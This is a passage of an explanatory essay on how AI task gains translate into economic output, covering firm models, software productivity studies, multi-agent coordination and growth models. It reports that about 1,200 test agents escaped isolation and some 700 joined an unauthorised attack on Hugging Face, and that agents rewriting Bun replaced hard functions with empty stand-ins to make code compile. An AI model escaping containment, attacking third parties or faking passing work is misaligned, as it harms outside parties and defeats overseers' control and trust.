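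To test their theory, the researchers combined the US Department of Labor's task lists for 872 occupations with Anthropic's data on the tasks people use Claude for. They asked GPT-5 mini to put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. Tasks done with AI formed longer runs than they did in 1,000 random reorderings, though the average run was only 1.45 tasks long.

The researchers then measured how scattered the AI-suitable tasks were. They merged neighbouring AI-suitable tasks, counted the separate pieces of work that remained, and divided by the original number of tasks. Among occupations with the same share of tasks exposed to AI, a 0.1 higher score was associated with a 1.4 to 2.3 percentage point lower share of tasks done with AI. This held under a broad definition of suitable tasks, but a stricter definition showed no clear relationship. For example, firefighting supervisors, sales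 engineers and history teachers each had 25 tasks, 32% of them exposed, but people used AI for more of the work where the exposed tasks were closer together.

Workers were 12 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task immediately before or after. The difference was only 4 or 5 points when the researchers compared tasks of the same detailed kind in different occupations. The data also do not show that anyone ran the tasks as a chain, since a worker could have used Claude for two neighbouring tasks on different days and checked both results. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that a task's position matters than it does for the proposed reason.

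### Factories and driverless taxis

Reordering steps is a small change compared with rebuilding a workplace. Arvind Narayanan used factory electrification to explain the difference in a July keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove the machines through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing steam with electricity and changing nothing else, but this did not bring the gains they expected. They gained more once they used electricity to put power wherever they needed it and arranged the factory around an assembly line. Narayanan says this took 40 years and required changes in training, hiring and labour law.

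In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David attributed the delay partly to the fact that replacing a factory that still worked was often unprofitable, even when a new one would have been better. Fast-growing industries could adopt the new layouts sooner because they were building new factories anyway. By the early 1920s, American factories had electrified only slightly more than half of their mechanical power.

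Software is much cheaper to replace than a building, so firms could reorganise around AI faster. But how a firm works also depends on contracts, regulations and other firms' systems. An accountancy firm can rewrite its software in a month and still wait years for clients to send usable records.

Driverless taxi companies made the task easier instead of waiting for cars that could drive anywhere. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs its taxis inside areas it has mapped and tested. In ambiguous situations, a car can request help from a remote worker, who answers questions or suggests a route while the car continues to drive itself. Alphabet reported in April 2025 that Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Waymo has since opened in more cities, including Atlanta and Miami.

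A taxi company can choose where it operates, so it can make money with a self-driving car that would fail on an unmapped mountain road. A person who needs one car for every journey cannot avoid such roads as easily. However, the company has to prepare each new area, which makes expansion slower than copying software.

Remote help is cheap if cars need it rarely and at different times. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Waymo's rival Cruise, said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. At 3%, a hundred cars would need three helpers on average. But as with voting, the system works less well when a shared problem causes many failures at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars requested confirmation at traffic lights that had gone dark. This created a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

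### How fast firms can redesign work

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that redesign will be slow. In the keynote, Narayanan divides progress into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with those products, and organisations then restructure to take full advantage of them. He expects the last stage to take decades and says it has hardly begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early. For example, if AI can write large, dependable programs, each team might have its own custom software, and many software companies might become unnecessary. That would require changes throughout the industry as well as better coding tools.

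Narayanan accepts that AI could eventually be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, so his disagreement with people who expect rapid change is mainly about speed. He allows that change could be faster if AI broke with past trends, for example by rapidly improving itself, but he doubts that any single lab achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The best reply is that new firms don't have to restructure. AT&T had to adapt its whole business before it could abandon manual switchboards, but a new accountancy firm can design its workflow around AI from the start. It can accept only clients with electronic records, hire people mainly to handle exceptions, and refuse work that its system does badly. Firms made only of AI agents would take this redesign further. David's history of electrification supports this reply, since new factory layouts spread sooner where firms were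 building new factories.

New firms still face some obstacles they can't control. UK directors, for example, must approve their company's accounts even when a new accountancy firm prepares them. New firms also need time to win customers. If firms built around AI had 0.1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would need nine years to reach half of it. That is much faster than factory electrification, but much slower than the improvement in AI models. Existing firms could speed this up by copying or buying the new ones, but they would still have to move their own clients and staff onto the better workflow.

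## Teams of people against copies of one model

People have different weaknesses, so a firm whose best accountant writes badly can hire someone else who writes well. A firm staffed only by copies of one AI model can't fill gaps this way, because every copy has the same weaknesses. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg (2026) build an economic model around this difference to study how firms made of people, AI or both would compete as AI improves. All three work at Google DeepMind, where Imas directs research on the economics of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They stress that their results are scenarios that follow from the economic model's assumptions, not forecasts.

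### The coder and the writer

In their main example, a product needs both coding and writing. A coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. A firm's competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills at the two tasks, y₁ and y₂:

L = 2 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂)

A coder working alone scores 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. If they work together, their average skill at each task is 5, so the pair scores 5.

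An AI with a skill of 3 at both tasks would outperform any one person in the example working alone, but any number of copies together would still score 3. If people and copies coordinated equally well, a firm would prefer the copies only if each cost less than 60% as much as a worker. Comparing an AI with individual people can therefore overstate how ready it is to replace a workforce.

The team's advantage depends on how badly a weak task hurts the product. The harmonic mean corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If good coding fully made up for bad writing, competence would be a plain average, and the coder would score 5 whether alone or in the pair.

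The AI in this example is always equally good at both skills, so it isn't jagged. A jagged AI would need people more. Copies of an AI with the coder's skills would score 1.8 no matter how many a firm ran, but adding an equal number of human writers would raise the score to 5.

### Competence and coordination

Besides six coders and six writers, the example has two coordinators. They have a skill of only 1 at each task but are very good at helping others work together. Everyone has a coordination score, which is 0.75 for coders and writers and 0.97 for coordinators. If c is the average coordination score in a firm of m workers, output per worker is

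L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. When c is below one, the last factor is the loss from having more colleagues to deal with. Output per worker is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1−c) − 1 workers. That is six workers when c is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99.

Doubling competence doubles output per worker at every firm size, so the best size stays the same. Better coordination makes larger firms worthwhile, which is also why a coordinator can be well paid despite having the lowest score of anyone working alone. Adding the two coordinators raises the total output of the twelve specialists from 165 to 182. Each coordinator earns 2.41 times the cost of running one copy of the AI, compared with 0.70 times if she worked alone.

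When the coordination score c is above one, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, so there is no best size. Imas and colleagues call AI that crosses this threshold "supercooperative". But just above the threshold, output per worker rises very slowly. By their formula, a large firm with a score of 1.05 would need about a million times as many copies to double its output per copy, compared with about three times as many at 1.6.

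The researchers admit that this formula is "a little 'ad hoc'". They prove their main results under more general assumptions, but the wages and firm sizes in the example depend on it.

### Four kinds of AI

The example has a very large market, where one firm could keep growing, and a small one, where demand soon runs out. The table gives the results for four kinds of AI, including artificial superintelligence (ASI), which passes both thresholds. The specialists are the coders and writers. Anyone who doesn't work gets 0.25.

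| | AI's skill at each task | AI's coordination | Best size of AI-only firm | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | | | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 7 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | 7 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | No limit | 0.41 | 0.25 | 13 |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | No limit | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

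Minimal AGI only matches the average person working alone. Each copy produces 4.9 units, about a third of what a specialist produces in a balanced team. But there are only twelve specialists, while firms can run as many copies as they like at a cost of 1 each. AI-only firms therefore bring the price of a unit down from 0.30 to 0.20, and wages fall even though nobody loses a job.

Supercompetent AI is better than the best person at both tasks. Specialists' wages fall by about 90%. Coordinators now earn more than specialists because they can make very productive copies of the AI work better together. AI-only firms still have about seven copies each.

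Supercooperative AI reduces specialists' wages almost as much, although it is no better at the tasks than minimal AGI. One giant AI-only firm takes over the large market, and the specialists find work in the small market, where a giant firm couldn't sell enough to benefit from its size. Imas and colleagues say regulation, competition between AI providers and limits on capacity would probably prevent such a takeover in practice.

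Employment holds up well in the table partly because people have such poor alternatives. Under ASI, a specialist earns only 0.02 more than someone who doesn't work.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

To show how people could lose their jobs, the researchers raise the value of not working to 1, the same as the cost of a copy. They then improve the AI in two ways.

In the first scenario, the AI coordinates well, at 0.96, but its skill at each task is only 3. A firm in the small market employs both specialists, who are more skilled, and copies of the AI, which coordinate better. As the AI's skill rises from 3 to 3.3, the number of specialists falls gradually from 4.6 to zero (the economic model allows fractions of workers). AI has already displaced most of the twelve specialists before this decline begins.

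In the second scenario, the AI has a skill of 4 and its coordination improves from 0.80. All twelve specialists have jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms and all twelve lose their jobs. The AI is still worse at the tasks than a balanced human team, which scores 5, and its coordination is well below the supercooperative threshold. A small improvement that would not show up on most tests could therefore have a large effect.

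More generally, losses are gradual when people and AI produce more in the same firm than in separate firms, and sudden when the reverse is true. The drop in the second scenario is so complete partly because all the specialists have the same alternative to working. If some had worse alternatives, they would accept lower wages and stay employed longer.

Wages change before employment does. As coordination improves from 0.80 to 0.85, a specialist's pay falls from 1.14 to 1, while employment stays the same. In a post about the research, Imas predicts that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment or market structure.

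### Whether different models have different gaps

The model has several types of people but only one type of AI. Using several AIs would help only if they were good at different things. If a firm could use one AI with the coder's skills and another with the writer's, the two would score 5 without any people. But if the second AI had skills of 8 and 1, the pair would still score only about 1.8.

Evidence from forecasting suggests that different models make very similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier studies of human forecasters. If three forecasters make equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts leaves (1 + 2ρ)/3 of the squared error. Averaging therefore reduces the squared error by 53% when the correlation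 is 0.2, but by only 15% when it is 0.77.

The gap between models and people may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the human figures come from different questions and even perfect forecasters make correlated errors. If an event with a 10% chance happens, everyone who correctly gave it 10% is wrong in the same direction.

Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because each question has a known answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used such tests and found that more accurate models share more errors. The researchers counted only questions that both models got wrong, so accurate models did not look similar just because both were usually right. If the pattern continues, adding a second model will help less as models improve. But some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and good models may choose the same one for that reason.

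Mixing models still has some value. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of identical agents with teams that used different models, different assigned roles (such as "expert mathematician") or both. Each additional identical agent helped less than the one before. More diverse teams did better with the same total number of model calls, and could match larger teams of identical agents.

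*MAESTRO* (2026) also found that models fail in characteristically different ways when they work as agents. But combining two models may not help if both fail at the same task, even for different reasons. On Surge AI's tax assignments, for example, no model did well enough to make up for the others' failures.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), a different group at Google, are more optimistic about combining agents. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, they suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. Such a society would have the human team's advantage only if its members had different strengths.

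### How well AI agents work together

In a companion essay, *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg emphasise coordination thresholds as a trigger for economic transformation. They think AI could eventually coordinate better than people, because people have limited attention, lose details when they hand over work, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of a model could pass on all their working files and pursue a single objective.

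Current agents are far from the supercooperative threshold, at which doubling the number of agents would double output, according to estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that Imas and colleagues cite. Ord estimates that output grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents raises output by 39 to 60%. These estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is a major reason to use many agents.

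Teams of agents spend part of their effort on communication. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that the number of reasoning turns grew with the number of agents raised to the power of 1.724, so twice as many agents needed about 3.3 times as many turns. One type of team used 44 turns, about six times as many as a single agent. Every system had about the same total amount of text for reasoning, so this team had much less per turn. Imas and colleagues report from the same study that adding agents reduced performance by 39 to 70% on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order.

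The best-known study of why agent teams fail is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts failures into 14 types, based on 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks. The types fall into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. Imas and colleagues cite failure rates of 41 to 87% from this study and blame the last two groups, but design mistakes by the people who built the systems also contributed. The failure rates don't measure how much teamwork hurts performance, because a single agent might have failed at many of the same tasks.

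Better models alone may not solve these problems. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that even organisations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if their structure is flawed. Clearer instructions may not be enough either. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Cemri and colleagues tried improving the agents' roles and the way the system directed them in an early version of the study, and found these changes insufficient.

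Some of the failures resemble those of human committees. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that worked together to forecast prediction market outcomes. In one case, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These individual cases don't show how common such failures are. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that AI teams often fail in the same ways as human teams, but can do so more frequently.

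Newer systems also have trouble dividing up work. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that agents trained together easily end up working independently. Imas and colleagues report that he attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to what single agents can do over long periods.

Yet agents can sometimes coordinate on a large scale without being asked to. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged some 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown in coordination because the agents shared false beliefs and did not simply carry out their assigned tasks. But organising 700 agents around one goal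 is also coordination. The economists' model uses a single number for how well agents work together, but a firm would also need to know whether the agents were working on what it had asked for.

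## Evidence on how task gains carry over to finished work

Software is the best field for tracing a gain from a single task to a finished product, because programmers' tools record each stage of the work. A programmer saves a set of related changes as a *commit*. When the work is ready, the programmer opens a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. The project's owners periodically package the result as a *release*, a numbered version that other people can install.

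### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured what happened at each stage when developers adopted AI. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and counted only work on public projects. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete from 2022, agents that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone and return a pull request. The developers adopted both kinds of agent in 2025, when the leading models ranged from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

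The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using the new tools privately. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
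| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not applicable | 30% |

The last column adds up separate estimates from different groups of developers, so no single group gained this much. But in every generation, the gains get smaller closer to the finished product, except for the jump in pull requests from agents that open pull requests themselves.

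Demirer and colleagues explain this with the weak-link model. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human work at the next. Suppose that all the later stages are one step, and that 1% more code or 1% more human work would each raise output by 0.5% at first. If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

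The elasticity is inferred from the pattern in the table and assumes that people do not move their time to the later stages. Developers who spend less time writing code could spend more time reviewing it. AI also tends to write wordier code, which inflates the top row.

The figure for releases covers only developers who had made a release in the 11 weeks before they adopted the tool, or 2,800 of the roughly 17,000 Claude Code users, so it leaves out anyone who shipped a first product thanks to AI. The effect also grew gradually over the 30 weeks and may not have reached its full size. On the other hand, people may adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run, and some of the AI effect could have the same cause.

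The researchers then checked whether people used the extra software by tracking new apps in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge until May 2026. From mid-2025 the number of new apps rose sharply at Apple and Chrome and mildly at Google, but changed little at SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. They may have been worse, or users may not have found them yet, and the data do not show which.

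### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits, and developers mostly used Claude Code, with models up to Claude Opus 4.6. An active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

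AI probably did not cause all of that rise. The researchers' preferred estimate, which compares each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, is a 46% gain. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, estimated average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows as developers use the tools more.

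The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

This result is compatible with the GitHub study. A pull request is a middle stage, and the GitHub developers also made large gains there. The study by He and colleagues did not measure releases or how much customers used the product, where the GitHub gains were smallest.

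At this company, work piled up at code review. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold but reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by using AI to review code. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%. Given the growth in volume, this implies that roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before. The share of all pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

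Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the merge rate is a weak check once software approves much of the work, and none of these measures would detect code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. Either much of the earlier human review added little, or the harm from dropping it has not yet appeared.

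Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from no effect. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

### Moving Bun to a new language

Far more of a gain can reach the finished product when software can check the whole result. Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript code, and people download it over 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The AI cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5.

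The old program fully described what the new one had to do, so nobody had to decide what to build. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million separate checks. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a form a computer can run, also found about 16,000 errors in the first full draft. Each was a small job that an agent could do.

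The work was also easy to split into pieces. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, and at the peak about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece, one copy wrote the code and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them.

Sumner spent three hours planning the translation with Claude, tried the method on three files, and then watched the agents for most of the 11 days. Early on, the agents disrupted one another's work with commands that set aside or discarded changes. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He usually corrected such problems by changing the agents' instructions rather than fixing the code himself. The work was therefore not automated end to end, although one person supervised what would otherwise have taken a team a year.

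The new version passed every test on all six platforms before Sumner merged it, but it still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, a necessary instruction ran in the version developers use for debugging but was missing from the version users receive. Another cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit some real projects exceeded.

Releasing the Rust version of Bun took longer than translating the code. On 19 July, more than nine weeks after the merge, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found that Claude Code was already running it on what he described as millions of devices. But the new version of Bun was still available separately only through the channel for early testers. In the meantime, the team had completed 11 rounds of security review and set up continuous automated testing.

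### Whole projects and separate tasks

Most paid work has no such tests, so a person has to judge the result. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents 240 freelance projects, including product design, animation, architecture, video games and data analysis. Each project had a brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work, which had taken a median of 11.5 hours and an average of about 29 hours per project. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the professional's.

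In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent was Manus, which completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Evaluators found poor quality in about 46% of the failed attempts, missing or incomplete work in 36%, damaged or unusable files in 18%, and inconsistencies in 15%, such as a house that looked different in different views. Some attempts had several faults. The models behind these scores are now a year old, so current agents may be able to complete more.

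Models did much better on separate professional tasks at about the same time. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues had experts compare AI's work with that of professionals without knowing which was which. The professionals had 14 years' experience on average. In the first results, the experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

Compounding errors could produce a difference of this size. If a project had five independent parts and an agent did each acceptably 47.6% of the time, it would get all five right in 2.4% of cases. But the two scores do not establish that compounding errors caused the difference, because the tests differ in much more than the size of the work. Many of the freelance projects required 3D models, video or sound, while *GDPval* consists mostly of documents, spreadsheets and presentations. *GDPval* also gives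 the model a well-specified request, as the MIT study of job tasks did. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more context, so some failures on real projects may come from missing information rather than a lack of skill.

The standards also differ. A report can be slightly worse than an expert's and still be usable, while a project with one corrupt file may be worthless to the client. To measure how much performance drops between separate tasks and whole projects, researchers would have to score the same projects twice, once as a whole and once as separate tasks, each given correct inputs. Still, this comparison shows that a high score on professional tasks is a poor predictor of how many complete projects an agent can deliver.

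### A shop run by an agent

Running a business has no final deliverable, and an early mistake can affect every later week. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), conducted with the AI-testing company Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes for far less than they were worth.

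In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent also got better tools, including software for keeping track of customers. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, customers could still manipulate the agent, and legal problems remained a serious obstacle.

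The experiment shows that an agent can make a small business profitable while remaining bad at parts of the job. An office shop can survive an occasional bad deal, but a larger company might not survive signing an unlawful contract or letting any determined customer talk it into a discount, so it would need people to watch for such cases. The experiment changed the models and the tools together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Anthropic's staff were also unusual customers, since many of them knew how to test a model's limits and enjoyed doing so.

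### Radiologists since 2016

These experiments cover months, but radiology has had a decade to respond to AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that within five years AI would read medical images better than radiologists, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Ten years later, radiologists are in demand. They earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a US government projection that radiology employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Data from the job site Indeed also showed more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier.

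Pay is a more informative figure than the number of radiologists, because limits on training places restrict how many there are in the United States. A moderate fall in demand for radiologists might therefore reduce their pay without reducing their number. Their high pay suggests that no such fall has happened. AI may still have saved them time, because demand for scans has grown as the population has aged. If reading images takes 40% of a radiologist's day and AI halves that time, each scan needs 20% less of the radiologist's time. A 25% increase in scans would then be enough to keep every radiologist fully employed.

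Rules also keep doctors involved even where the software is accurate, because patients generally cannot buy an AI reading on its own. The radiology case is good evidence that a forecast about one task, even a central one, can be a poor forecast about a job. It is weaker evidence about present-day models, because for most of the decade radiology software consisted of narrow programs that each looked for a few conditions.

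### What accounts for the gap

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the gap between task gains and finished output, but some of these cases isolate one cause better than others. AI's own weaknesses are clearest in the Remote Labor Index. The projects were already specified, and an acceptable result didn't depend on a slow organisation changing or on finding a customer, so nearly all the failures came from the agent's work or the tools it had.

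In the GitHub study, part of the gap may come from what the researchers counted. On a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling as equal, about two-thirds of the decline between commits and releases occurs between pull requests and the number of projects a developer works on. But a developer who adds twice as many features to one product is still working on one project, and a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one release. The 30% figure could understate how much useful software reached users, although the app store data don't show that people used more of it.

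It is hard to tell whether human review or weak AI is limiting output, since people review AI's work largely because it makes mistakes. The company with the doubling target reduced its human review before anyone had shown that this was safe, which suggests that how much review limits output is partly the company's choice. Its reviewers were still a constraint, as AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month.

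The two software studies disagree about whether developers' gains came from better models or from better ways of using them. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out, and Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to better models. In the study by He and colleagues, gains grew as each developer used AI more, but the researchers could not separate this effect from improvements in the models. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Other firms could catch up quickly by buying better models if those drive the gains, but each firm will need months of practice first if experience matters more.

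Lack of demand is the most likely limit in the app stores, where supply grew but total use did not. Faster coding or review would not give people more time to use new apps. AI might still help by making better apps or matching apps to the people who want them, but Demirer and colleagues found little sign of better matching by spring 2026. In radiology, by contrast, growing demand kept people employed.

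## How much economic growth uneven automation can produce

Developers who adopted AI coding tools wrote many times more code but made only about 30% more releases. Growth in computing power has had a similarly limited effect on the American economy. People have about 100 million times as many transistors in their desktop computers as in the 1970s, yet income per person still grows at roughly 2% a year, as it has for 150 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) attributes this to weak links. A computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing.

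In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how much past economic growth came from automation, then simulated how much growth AI might add. The March 2026 version carries a warning that the numbers may change.

### Slow people and fast machines

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine can do it as cheaply as a person. The switch saves nothing at first, but savings grow because machines keep improving and people barely do. They estimate that in US private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. At that rate, after 20 years the task would cost about half as much with a machine as with a person, even if wages and the cost of renting machines had not changed.

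Productivity growth, meaning growth in output from a given amount of labour and capital, then has two parts:

productivity growth = growth common to all tasks + (capital's share of income × machines' lead)

Between 1950 and 2023, productivity grew by 1.2% a year. Capital received 35% of income on average, so the machines' lead of 3.6 points a year contributed about 1.3 points (0.35 × 3.6). Everything else subtracted about 0.1 points.

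When σ is below one, people spend a smaller share of their income on a task as it gets cheaper. Capital's share of income would therefore have shrunk if machines had not kept taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If machines had improved just as fast but taken over no new tasks after 1950, capital's share would have been almost zero in 2023, rather than the actual 42%. Productivity growth would have been about one percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87%.

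On this account, uneven automation produced most of the growth in American productivity since 1950, even though people still worked in every industry. It did so only because machines kept taking over more kinds of work. An AI that kept improving at mathematics and code but never learned anything else would add less to growth each year.

### How firm the 87% is

No official statistics record which tasks machines did in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure automation. The tool listed tasks that were essential in each industry throughout the period and that people could do in principle, then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to find the margin of error.

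The estimates imply that machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the machines' minimum lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that automation mattered much. The result also depends on σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. With σ at 0.1, freezing automation would have removed at least 57% of productivity growth. With σ at 0.5, it would have removed 134%, so productivity would have fallen. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarises a talk the two economists gave in February, put automation's contribution at "around half".

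Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks where labour is most expensive. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard is often easy for machines. They further assume that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly if nobody could use them for anything new, though they concede that research would probably have shifted elsewhere.

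### Two simulated futures

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation speeds up research and new ideas make more tasks worth automating. They run the model once with machines improving as they have in private business generally, and once with all machines improving as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
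|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060 |

Infinite income is impossible in reality. In the model, it means that the growth rate rises without limit, which happens only if people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. They chose that rate "via introspection". In the slower simulation, whether the last 3% of tasks is ever automated makes no visible difference for 75 years.

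In the faster simulation, weak links delay the explosion by about 40 years, even with machines improving this quickly everywhere. That result is more useful than the simulated growth rates, which aren't a forecast from today's economy because the United States did not have 4.2% growth in 2020 or settle at such a rate afterwards. The numbers are also still changing, and in Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, growth in the faster simulation reaches 13% by 2040.

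Growth eventually accelerates without limit if a number called Φ, which measures how strongly extra output feeds back into further growth, is above one. Φ is 2.06 in the faster simulation and 0.95 in the slower one, where growth would settle at 19% a year in the very distant future. By the economists' approximate formula, an automation rate of 2% a year instead of 1.7% would raise Φ above one in the slower simulation too. ChatGPT's estimates are not precise enough to determine whether Φ is above or below one in that simulation.

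### Why unlimited software adds only 2%

Jones's example of unlimited software uses a formula that fits any part of the economy. If people now spend a share s of GDP on something that becomes unlimited, and nothing else changes, GDP rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the formula for the ceiling on output when nobody changes jobs, but with shares of spending instead of shares of tasks. Software accounts for 2% of spending, so s is 0.02, and when σ is 0.5 the factor is 1/0.98, or about 1.02. The table gives the factor for software and for larger parts of the economy.

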